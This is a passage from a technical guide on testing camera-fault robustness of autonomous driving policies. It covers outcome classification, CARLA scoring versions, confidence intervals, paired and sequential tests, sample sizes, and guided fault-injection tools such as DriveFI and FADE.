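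Counting every safe stop as a pass creates the opposite problem, because a policy that stops at the slightest blur would get a perfect result. The tester can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which outcomes are acceptable for each fault and severity. For example, a car with a few dead pixels should drive to the end of the road, but a car with no image from its only camera should stop. I would count a completed drive without an image as a failure, since only a straight and empty road prevented an accident.

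 The clean runs need the same check, because a stop with a healthy camera is a false alarm.

A stop also has to meet conditions before it counts as safe. We require the invented car to stand still for five seconds with all four corners inside its lane. Regulators may demand more, and a stop that is acceptable on an empty road could be deadly on a motorway.

Even this simple condition is hard to meet in a bend. Suppose the image disappears as the car enters the bend of 25 m radius at 8 m/s, and the car brakes in a straight line. Its front corner reaches the lane edge after about 5.4 m. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it stops after 16 m with its centre 4.7 m from the lane centre. To stop before the lane edge, it has to brake immediately at about 6 m/s², an emergency stop that a driver behind may not expect.

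### One outcome for every run

Sorting each run into one of six outcomes keeps these differences visible. The table does this for the 100 invented runs with dirt on the lens. The tester checks the rows from top to bottom and uses the first that fits, so a run in which the car leaves its lane and then hits a tree counts as a collision.

| Outcome | Rule for the invented car | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | touches any vehicle, person or object | 3 |
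| Boundary exit | centre crosses the lane edge | 9 |
| Completion with violation | reaches the end, but its side crossed the lane edge | 15 |
| Completion without violation | reaches the end and stays in its lane | 58 |
| Safe stop | stands still for five seconds with all corners in the lane, and never crossed the edge | 8 |
| Unsafe stop or timeout | stops in any other way, or takes more than 60 seconds | 7 |

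All three cars that collided had already left their lane, so the 12 runs in which the car's centre crossed the line are these three and the nine boundary exits. Three of the seven cars in the last row had their side over the line. Those three runs and the 15 completions with a violation make up the 18 runs with a largest error between 1.1 and 2.0 m.

If four of the nine cars that left their lane returned to it and reached the end, the simple completion rate would be 77 per cent, even though only 58 per cent of runs finished without a violation. Readers who disagree about whether a safe stop is a success can calculate their own rate from the six counts.

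If the simulator crashes during a run, the tester should repeat the run and report how often this happened. But if the faulty image makes the policy's own program crash, that is a result of the test. Two of the object detectors in Ceccarelli and Secci's study stopped running on some of the altered images. In a car, the outcome would depend on what the vehicle does when the policy sends no commands, so the test should continue until the car stops, leaves its lane or hits something.

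### Runs cut short by a crash

A crash ends the run early, so the test can't show how the policy would have driven the rest of the route. The run should still count as one failure in the total number of runs. Excluding it as incomplete would remove the worst drives from the results.

Early crashes can also make other failures look rarer. Suppose a mild fault causes no collisions and ten boundary exits in 100 runs. In another 100 runs, a stronger fault causes 60 collisions near the start and eight boundary exits among the remaining 40 cars. The number of boundary exits has fallen from ten to eight, but the rate among cars still driving has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The tester should report collisions and boundary exits together, and state how many cars were still driving when the later failures happened. The 20 per cent figure may also mislead, because the cars that survived the start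 may have had easier roads.

Averages over time are misleading when a run ends in a crash. If a car stays within 10 cm of the lane centre for five seconds and then hits a barrier, its average cross-track error is low. A comparison of average errors should use only the part of the road that both cars drove, with the crashes reported alongside.

If the car crashes before the fault begins, the fault cannot be the cause. The tester should remove such a run from both the failures and the total, and report it with the clean results.

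### The CARLA driving score

Many published results combine progress and safety in one number, the driving score of the CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving policies. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula:

driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

R is the percentage of the route completed, and P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Each type of infraction has a coefficient, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic can add as much as 0.4 for each quarter of the route.

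The older version multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets this factor at 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The invented drives below include only the infractions listed.

| Invented drive | Route completed | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its camera and stops safely halfway | 50% | 50 | 50 |
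| Drives on, hits a pedestrian and finishes | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Drives on, hits one car and finishes | 100% | 60 | 59 |
| Drives on, hits five cars and finishes | 100% | 8 | 22 |

In CARLA, a safe stop halfway along the route and a completed drive that runs over a pedestrian both score 50. Hitting one car and continuing to the end scores higher than stopping halfway. A policy can finish the route after a collision. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe one that turned left into oncoming traffic, hit a vehicle, returned to its lane and completed the route.

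The same researchers showed that the old formula rewarded stopping early on long routes. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction completed, and I the average factor by which infractions reduce the score per kilometre. The expected score is then roughly:

100 × x × I^(xL)

The score is highest when the car stops after a fraction x = −1 / (L × ln I) of the route. For the paper's policy, with L about 10.3 and I about 0.43, that fraction was 0.115, or about 1.2 km. In a test on long routes, the policy completed 68.5 per cent of the distance and scored 0.96 when it drove normally. When it stopped early, it completed 11.5 per cent and scored 5.10, although its driving had not improved.

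CARLA introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 to remove the advantage of stopping early. Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, with a penalty that would total k over the full route. After it completes a fraction x of the route, its new score is about 100x / (1 + kx), which always rises as the car drives further. That is reasonable for ordinary benchmarking, where stopping early is a trick to gain points. In a fault test, however, stopping early may be the correct response, and the score gives the car no credit for it.

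The scoring also deducts little for leaving the road. CARLA deducts the share of the route driven off-road, so a car that spends 10 m of a 200 m route on the grass and then returns would score about 95. The drive ends only if the car strays more than 30 m from the route, which is more than ten times the distance at which the invented car is entirely outside its lane.

Bench2Drive also reports a stricter success rate, which counts a route as a success only if its driving score is 100. Zimmerlin and colleagues' policy had an average driving score of 84 but a success rate of 67 per cent. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that a success rate can't show how bad the failures were, so running a stop sign and hitting a pedestrian count the same.

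A tester who wants to compare results with published ones can still report the driving score, but should name the version and keep the list of infractions so that anyone can recalculate the score. For example, the sample result on CARLA's page for version 2.1 has a penalty of 0.8 for a run with one red-light infraction, while the formula on the same page gives 0.71.

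## How many trials are needed

Once every run has a verdict, the tester can divide the number of failures by the number of runs, but the result depends partly on luck. The first plan for the invented car was to test each of its seven faults once on each of ten roads. If dirt on the lens made the car fail one drive in four, the car would still pass all ten drives about 6 per cent of the time, so ten passes would not show that dirt is harmless.

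### The binomial model and its intervals

The binomial model gives the chance of each possible failure count. It assumes a fixed number of independent trials, each of which either passes or fails, with the same chance of failing every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in n trials is:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose a car fails 7 of 50 drives with dirt on the lens, each on a different road. Some roads are harder than others, but if the tester picks them at random, every drive has the same chance of failing before its road is chosen. This isn't true if the tester searches for drives that fail. The estimated failure rate is 14 per cent. Even if that were exactly right, 50 new drives would produce exactly seven failures only 16 per cent of the time, and could easily produce four or ten.

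A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimated failure rate as a range. If a 95 per cent interval works as it should, about 95 of every 100 test campaigns will produce a range that contains the true rate. For k failures in n trials, the formula in most textbooks is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n is the estimated rate and the square root is its standard error. If the car passes all 50 trials, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 50 passes can't prove that the car never fails.

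The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from p̂. Solving for p gives:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent

If 7 of 50 trials fail, the interval is centred on 16.6 per cent with a half-width of 9.6 points, so it runs from about 7 to 26 per cent.

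The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which seven or more failures would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which seven or fewer would.

| Method | 7 failures in 50 | No failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 4.4% to 23.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 7.0% to 26.2% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5.8% to 26.7% | 0% to 7.1% |

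Researchers who test language models disagree about the textbook formula for confidence intervals, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. This warning applies to fault campaigns, which often have 10 to 50 trials per setting.

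Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes Wilson as a compromise between the textbook formula and Clopper-Pearson. I would use Wilson to compare faults. Clopper-Pearson suits a safety claim better because its coverage never falls below the stated 95 per cent, whereas Wilson's can fall slightly below it for some rates.

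### When the car never fails

A tester who sees no failures usually wants only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the one-sided 95 per cent bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 drives without a failure, the bound is 5.8 per cent. The table gives 7.1 per cent because its intervals are two-sided. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 6 per cent here. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that the Wilson limit for zero failures has much the same form, but also works for fewer than three trials, where 3/n exceeds 100 per cent.

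| Drives without a failure | The failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many drives. Testing one fault at one severity with 2,995 drives of 25 seconds each takes almost 21 hours of simulated time.

A car must also be much better than the bound to be likely to pass such a test. A car that fails one drive in 200 has half the failure rate that a 1 per cent target allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 drives without a failure. Even a car that fails one in 1,000 has only a 74 per cent chance. The tester can instead plan 473 drives and allow one failure, which gives the same 1 per cent bound and raises the second car's chance of passing to 92 per cent. The tester must choose this plan before starting, because extending a 299-drive test after its first failure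 gives a bad car a second chance to pass.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies takes more drives than many testers expect, because both failure counts vary. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates and p̄ their average. The number of drives needed for each policy is roughly:

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good policies to 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 per cent. To tell a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one, the tester needs about 199 drives with each policy. For 90 against 85 per cent, the number rises to 686, mainly because halving the gap cuts the denominator to a quarter. The number also depends on the rates themselves, since results vary most when success and failure are about equally likely.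 For the same 10-point gap between 60 and 70 per cent, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 trials per policy.

Research on robot arms usually uses only 10 to 60 hardware trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). With 50 drives per policy, a test would detect a difference between success rates of 90 and 80 per cent only about 29 per cent of the time. Failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the policies are equally good.

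In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm controlled by a learned policy called Octo put a toy carrot on a plate. Distracting objects lay nearby in an average of 20 per cent of trials in one setting and 40 per cent in the other. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials in the first setting and 59 of 100 in the second, and no method they tried could establish a difference. They estimate that establishing one would take about 500 trials per setting if those were the true success rates. The formula above gives about 450.

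### Driving the same roads with and without the fault

The tester can reduce the number of drives needed by using the same roads and random seeds with and without the fault. Suppose the car drives 100 new, difficult roads twice, once with a clean lens and once with a dirty one.

| Invented result | Dirty lens: fail | Dirty lens: pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean lens: fail** | 20 roads | 2 roads |
| **Clean lens: pass** | 12 roads | 66 roads |

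The car fails on 22 roads with a clean lens and 32 with a dirty one. A test that treats these as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.11 (the chance of a difference at least this large if dirt has no effect). Most researchers would not accept that as evidence of harm.

McNemar's exact test uses only the 14 roads where the two results differ. If dirt had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to differ in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of at most 2 heads in 14 tosses is (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴, or 0.0065. Doubling this chance, because the dirt could also have helped, gives p = 0.013.

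Pairing helps because the 20 roads that are too hard in both conditions no longer add noise to the comparison. Miller's general rule is that when two models answer the same questions, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of their scores, so the gain is largest when both models tend to fail the same questions. On these invented roads, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 6.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Without it, the tester would need about three times as many roads for the same precision.

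The coin-toss argument still holds when the simulator is flaky. If a road's result changes at random, a failure is as likely in the clean run as in the dirty one, so flakiness adds noise without favouring either run. The test requires the tester to treat both runs alike. Repeating only the failed dirty drives, for example, would give them extra chances to pass.

### Why fifty drives on ten roads are not fifty trials

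Each of the 50 drives, 7 of which failed, was on a different road. Driving five times on each of the ten existing roads would also give 50 results, but a car that leaves its lane on a sharp bend in the first drive will probably do so again in the second.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results on one road are. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between roads. At ρ = 0, another drive on the same road is as informative as a drive on a new one. At ρ = 1, every repeat gives the same result. For m drives on each road, the number of independent trials that n drives are worth is:

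effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between outcomes on the same road is ρ = 0.3 and each road is driven five times, the number of drives must be divided by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so 50 drives give about as much information as 23 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a 14 per cent failure rate then widens from 7–26 per cent to about 5–33 per cent.

| Roads × drives on each | Total drives | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
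|---|---|---|
| 10 × 5 | 50 | 23 |
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 25 × 2 | 50 | 38 |
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 50 |

Driving the same ten roads repeatedly can never give more information than 10 / 0.3, or about 33, independent trials. Miller finds a similar limit when testers ask a language model for several answers to each question. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking for two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of answers reduces it by more than two thirds. When he accounted for related questions in real tests, one standard error was three times as large as the ordinary formula gave.

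It is easy to treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent results, even with a good interval formula. *VoLo* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for robot systems tested in 42 trials each, and explains why the textbook formula would be unreliable for so few. But those trials were three attempts at each of 14 tasks, and the Wilson formula treats them as 42 independent results. If some tasks are much harder than others, the intervals are too narrow for estimating the success rate on new tasks.

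What counts as one trial depends on the claim being tested. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, says that for a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, counts a whole run as one trial because each job starts from the state the previous one ended in. By the same reasoning, sensor freezes in three bends of one drive are not three trials, since the car may enter the second bend already off centre.

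Statistical software can correct the standard error for such groups, but the correction is unreliable when there are few groups. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns of this for small numbers of runs, and in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues the corrected intervals were still too narrow for small samples. Ten roads are probably too few for the correction to be reliable. Driving once on each of 50 roads avoids the problem.

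### When to add roads and when to add seeds

New roads are better than new seeds for a claim about roads in general, especially if the simulator can generate roads automatically. New seeds are better if the claim concerns only these ten roads, for instance because they form a fixed acceptance course. The differences between roads are then part of what the tester is measuring, and more drives on each road can make the average as precise as the tester needs. Extra seeds also help diagnose failures. If the car fails all five drives on a road, the road probably has a feature the policy can't handle, while one failure in five suggests that the car is only just staying in its lane.

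Repeating a drive with a new seed adds information only if the seed changes the drive. In a fully deterministic simulator, five repeats with the same settings give the same result, so ρ is 1. A new seed changes the pattern of Gaussian noise, but it may have no effect on a drive with a frozen image on an empty road. To get a new trial for such a fault, the tester has to vary when the freeze starts, the car's initial position or its speed, and should draw these values from a range fixed in advance.

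A deterministic test still leaves the failure rate uncertain. Suppose the car would fail on each of ten roads with 30 per cent of possible noise patterns. If the tester fixes one pattern per road, the car always passes or always fails on that road. The tester might count one failure or five, and repeating the drives would not correct the total. Miller gives a similar warning about removing the randomness from a language model's answers. In his example of true-or-false questions, this triples the smallest variance that the tester can reach by repeating questions.

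Determinism is still useful in paired tests. If a drive passes without the fault and fails with it, and nothing else changed, the fault caused the failure on that road. It remains uncertain how many other roads would give the same result.

### Sampling from a large set of faults

Engineers who test computer chips face the same problem on a larger scale, because a chip has far too many bits to corrupt each one in turn. They usually inject a random selection of faults. Leveugle and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, proposed a way to calculate how many they need for a stated margin of error and confidence. For a list of N possible faults, the number is:

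n = N / ( 1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p(1 − p)) )

Here e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence or 2.58 for 99, and p is a guess at the failure rate. The safest guess is 0.5, because it gives the largest n.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, applied the formula to stuck bits in the stored parameters of two image-recognition networks. One network had about 17 million possible faults and the other 141 million. For a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99 per cent confidence, the formula gave 16,625 injections for the first and 16,639 for the second, because the number of possible faults hardly affects the result once that number is large.

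A sample large enough for a whole network can be too small for a single layer. Of the 16,625 faults sampled in the smaller network, 27 fell in the first layer, which would leave a margin of about 25 points for that layer. Ruospo and colleagues therefore recommend a separate sample for every part that the tester wants to compare. Keeping the network-wide margin for each layer raises the total to 307,650 faults. A driving test has the same problem. For a margin of 5 points at 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 385 drives, but spreading them over seven faults leaves 55 per fault and a margin of about 13 points for each.

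The formula also works when a tester has listed every combination of settings. Five severities, three starting places and four durations on ten roads made 600 possible drives for one fault of the invented car. Running a random 235 of them would estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share of the 600 that fail. This works only if each combination always gives the same result, and the estimate applies only to those ten roads. If the tester wants to cover roads, speeds and noise patterns in general, N is practically infinite and the formula simplifies to n = t² × p(1 − p) / e².

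A margin of error of 5 percentage points, or even 1, is too wide for rare failures. An estimate of 0.1 per cent, give or take 1 point, can't distinguish a car that fails one drive in 1,000 from one that fails ten in 1,000. For such rates, the tester needs the zero-failure bound.

### Testing seven faults at once

When a fault is harmless, a comparison at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing that it causes harm. If all seven faults were harmless and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent.

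The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent equally among the seven tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0071. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm just as strictly but finds more real effects. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is looser and aims only to keep false alarms to an average of 5 per cent of the reported effects. It finds the last sorted p-value below its limit and reports that fault and all those with smaller p-values.

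| Invented fault result | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 0.0004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Frozen image | 0.002 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| Delayed image | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| Dirt | 0.013 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| Shifted image | 0.030 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| Low light | 0.045 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
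| Loss of focus | 0.600 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Faults reported** | | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Without a correction, the tester would report six. The dirt result, 12 roads against 2, is significant only under the most lenient method. In a safety test, a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, so I would use Benjamini-Hochberg to decide which faults need more drives and Holm for the final claims. Both corrections have to include every comparison the tester made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all pairs of models so that users can't correct only for the results they choose to report.

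Some claims about several faults need no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the car passes 299 drives under each of the seven faults, and the tester concludes that all seven failure rates are below 1 per cent. If that conclusion is false, at least one fault has a failure rate of 1 per cent or more, and the car had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 drives under that fault. The chance of wrongly making the whole claim is therefore also at most 5 per cent. But if the tester planned to report whichever faults the car passed, there would be seven chances to make a false claim. To keep the chance of any false claim within 5 per cent, each fault would then need 492 drives without a failure.

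In 2025, Snyder and colleagues tested whether one robot policy was better than another on all three tasks in a set. They ran each test at the 1 per cent level and added the levels to get 3 per cent for the combined claim. By the argument above, the combined claim holds at the 1 per cent level, so their result is stronger than they reported.

### Stopping early

Testers who look at the results as they arrive may stop when the answer seems clear, and the formulas so far can then be misleading. Suppose the car's true failure rate is 10 per cent, and each tester drives until the first failure, then reports one failure in however many drives it took. The reported rates average about 26 per cent, because short, unlucky campaigns produce very high rates.

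Repeating a significance test as trials accumulate also creates false findings. Snyder and colleagues took a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials and applied it again after every new trial. They then got false differences between equally good policies more often than the test's stated error rate allowed. For the same reason, a tester who gets a nearly significant result can't simply add 20 more drives and run the test again.

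Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results. With STEP, the method in the 2025 paper, the tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an error limit, such as 5 per cent, in advance. STEP spreads this limit over all the points at which the tester could stop, then calculates which results would justify stopping at each one. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 trials and the other in 92 per cent, and STEP would have needed 19 trials of each. For two policies that stacked cubes in 0 and 3 per cent of simulated trials, it needed 225. The tester doesn't have to know beforehand whether the difference between the policies is large or small.

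The 2026 paper uses a rule simple enough to work by hand. The tester scores each drive from 0 to 1, starts with an evidence value X of 1, and updates it after each pair of drives:

new X = X × (1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy))

The tester sets ξ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair's results. With ξ = 0.5 and a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, X rises by 50 per cent when only the new policy passes, falls by 50 per cent when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better when X reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5 per cent error limit. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks.

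If the new policy won eight pairs and lost none, that would be enough, because X would reach 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. With 12 wins and 2 losses in any order, X ends at 1.5¹² × 0.5², or about 32. The published method adjusts ξ as results arrive, and usually reaches a decision in fewer trials.

The method can use partial credit because scores need not be 0 or 1. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed five simulated robot tasks that had taken 2,000 runs in the original study. STEP would have needed 1,280 runs with pass-or-fail results, and the new method needed 598 with partial credit. A driving test could score the share of the road that the car completes before leaving its lane. This would compare policies by average distance, though, and the policy that gets further on average may still leave its lane on more roads.

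Both methods assume independent trials, so each new pair of drives should use a new road. They choose between policies, but they don't make the ordinary confidence interval valid when a tester stops early. To report a rate in that case, the tester needs a confidence sequence, a wider interval that is valid whenever the tester stops.

If a plan requires 299 drives without a failure, the tester can stop at the first failure without using a special method, because the remaining drives can't change the verdict. The tester should then report only that the car did not meet the 1 per cent bound, and should not estimate its failure rate from the shortened run.

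### A trial budget for the invented car

The *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* review notes that one large robotics group chose 50 trials per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, without deriving those numbers. At a 50 per cent success rate, they give margins of error of about 13 and 7 percentage points. For the invented car, the tester can instead derive the number of trials from the claims.

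The main claim is a failure rate for each of the seven faults, at one severity and with one rule for when the fault starts. The simulator generates 100 new roads, and the car drives each one once with a healthy camera and once with each fault. If the car fails 14 of the 100 drives under one fault, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 9 to 22 per cent. If it never fails, the one-sided upper bound is 3 per cent. Each fault is compared with the clean runs using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. To meet Holm's strictest threshold, a fault must cause failures on at least nine roads that the car passes with a healthy camera, if there are no roads where the car fails only with the healthy camera.

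The tester also wants to show that a quarter-second freeze at the start of a bend causes failure in less than 1 per cent of drives. The earlier calculation gave a drift of only 8 cm for this freeze, so the car has a reasonable chance of passing 299 drives.

| Purpose in the invented campaign | Drives | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Check for flaky results: 30 scenarios, ten runs each | 300 | 2.1 h |
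| Failure rates: 100 roads, seven faults and a clean run | 800 | 5.6 h |
| Two more seeds on 20 of those roads, in all eight conditions | 320 | 2.2 h |
| Quarter-second freeze: 299 new roads with a bend | 299 | 2.1 h |
| **Total** | **1,719** | **about 12 h** |

Before the campaign, the tester randomly picks the 20 roads that will get extra seeds. The tester leaves these repeat drives out of the failure rates and uses them to estimate ρ, which the next campaign will need. If a fault has no random element, the tester varies the car's starting position instead of the seed. Testing one fault at all five severities on the 100 roads, instead of just one severity, would add 400 drives, or almost three hours.

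With only one hour of simulated time, the tester could run 144 drives, enough to test seven faults and the clean run on 18 roads. Even with no failures, this would only show that each failure rate is below 15 per cent. Testing just the two most worrying faults and the clean run would allow 48 roads and lower the bound to 6 per cent.

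## Searching for the faults that do most harm

A campaign that estimates failure rates spreads its drives over many roads and faults, so it can easily miss a failure that depends on several conditions at once. Suppose the invented car fails only if its image freezes for two seconds as it enters a sharp bend. The tester picks at random from seven faults, four durations and ten roads, three of which have such a bend, and starts the fault at a random time. The chance of hitting this combination is 1/7 × 1/4 × 3/10 × 4/100, or one in 2,333. There is about a 65 per cent chance that a thousand random drives would all miss it. A guided search improves the odds by using knowledge of the car, or the results of earlier drives, to choose what to try next.

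### DriveFI: predicting the critical frame

DriveFI, the tool behind *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts the effect of a fault before simulating it. It uses a safety margin measured in metres:

safety potential = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

In the paper's example, another car cuts in on a motorway and the margin drops from 20 m to 2 m. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can no longer stop in time. DriveFI looks for such moments in five steps:

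1. It drives each scenario without a fault and records the software's variables at every frame.
2. It trains a Bayesian network on fault-free runs and runs with random faults. The network is a map of which variables influence which others, with a probability attached to each link.
3. For each recorded frame, it replaces one variable with a corrupted value, and the network predicts how the car will be moving at the next frame.
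4. It calculates the new stopping distance and marks the fault as critical if the margin was positive before the fault and is zero or negative after it.
5. It simulates the marked faults one at a time.

The researchers used this search on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in three urban scenarios of 2,400 frames each. With 41 types of fault, there were 295,200 possible injections. In under four hours, DriveFI marked 561 of these as critical, and 460 of them (82 per cent) caused a hazard in simulation. A hazard meant coming within 1 m of an obstacle ahead or moving 0.8 m from the lane centre.

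None of the 41 fault types altered a camera image. DriveFI corrupted the values that one software module passes to the next, for a single frame. The paper's examples are:

- the type and width of the lane
- the distance and class of an object according to the camera, the LiDAR or both combined
- the position, speed and acceleration of the car and of obstacles
- the throttle, brake and steering values
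- the input and output of the controller that smooths these commands.

Depending on the variable, the tool set it to its maximum or minimum, doubled or halved it, or changed its category, such as by making an obstacle "disappear". Throttle values accounted for 24 per cent of the critical faults, and the search never selected the camera's object class. The results show which internal errors are dangerous in Apollo, but not which lens or cable fault would cause them.

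The comparison with random injection is weaker than it sounds. The paper reports that 5,000 random experiments over several weeks found no hazard, but 2,400 of these flipped bits in the graphics processor of a different driving system, NVIDIA's DriveAV, on different roads. If the 460 confirmed hazards were the only ones among the 295,200 possible injections, about one in 640 random injections of the same kind would cause a hazard. If the other 2,600 runs had all been of this kind, they would have found about four hazards on average, with about a 2 per cent chance of finding none. But the researchers split their software-level injections between DriveAV and Apollo, and if only half of the 2,600 ran on Apollo, the chance of finding none there would be about 13 per cent. Random injection also caused some hazards when the fault lasted for many frames instead of one.

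The paper's claim of a 3,690-fold speed-up compares those four hours with the 615 days needed to simulate every fault in one scenario. The four hours covered three scenarios but did not include the 54 hours of simulation that confirmed the predictions. With all three scenarios and the confirmation runs included, the speed-up is about 760-fold, which is still large but leaves out the runs that trained the network. The number of dangerous faults the network missed is unknown, because the 82 per cent measures only how often its warnings were right.

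The 460 hazards came from 68 frames. In many of these frames, a pedestrian had just appeared, the car was beginning to brake, or the car was on a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow. A developer may therefore have only a few weaknesses to fix.

The invented policy has almost none of Apollo's internal variables, but the tester can still predict the critical frames. For each of the 500 frames in a clean run, a short program can hold the current steering angle for two seconds and calculate whether the car would cross the lane edge. On a road with one long bend of 25 m radius, the program would mark about 21 frames before the bend begins and a similar number before it ends. The tester then simulates about 40 freezes instead of 500.

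### Triggers from a hazard analysis

A tester can also find dangerous moments without a trained model. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that starts from accidents and works back to the commands that could cause them. For a collision with the car in front, one such command is to accelerate when the gap is already short and closing. The researchers therefore injected the fault only when the gap was below a safe limit of about two to three seconds and the car was moving faster than the one ahead.

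They planned 5,640 guided and 5,640 random injections into openpilot.

| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Planned injections | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that became active | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per active fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per planned injection | 23.3% | 29.0% |

The paper concludes that guided injection covers hazards better than random timing. This is true per active fault, but random timing found more hazards per planned injection, because the trigger condition never occurred in 1,962 guided runs. A tester could avoid most of these wasted runs by first checking whether the condition occurs in each scenario's fault-free run, since the car drives the same way until the fault begins.

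The benefit of guiding the faults also depended on their type. With rain added to the camera images, 140 guided faults caused 130 hazards, while 200 random ones caused 135. With random errors in the radar data, guided faults caused hazards 36 per cent of the time and random ones 54 per cent. The random faults lasted longer, which may explain part of this difference.

For the invented car, the equivalent dangerous command is to steer straight where the road bends. The trigger is a bend less than 8 m ahead, which the car reaches within a second.

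### FADE: evolving a fault against a clean run

DriveFI and the openpilot study search mainly for the best moment to inject a fault. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead search for the worst settings of a fault, such as the size and angle of raindrops on the lens. Their tool, FADE, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds a system many varied inputs to make it fail. It tests Apollo with 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of LiDAR fault.

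For each fault, FADE generates 100 traffic scenarios and drives each one without the fault. If that fault-free run contains no violation, FADE tries four random versions of the fault in the same scenario. A genetic algorithm scores each version by how much closer the car comes to a collision than in the fault-free run, and by how far the car's path deviates. It then combines the settings of the most harmful versions and makes small random changes to produce the next generation. The search stops when the best four versions stay the same for three generations.

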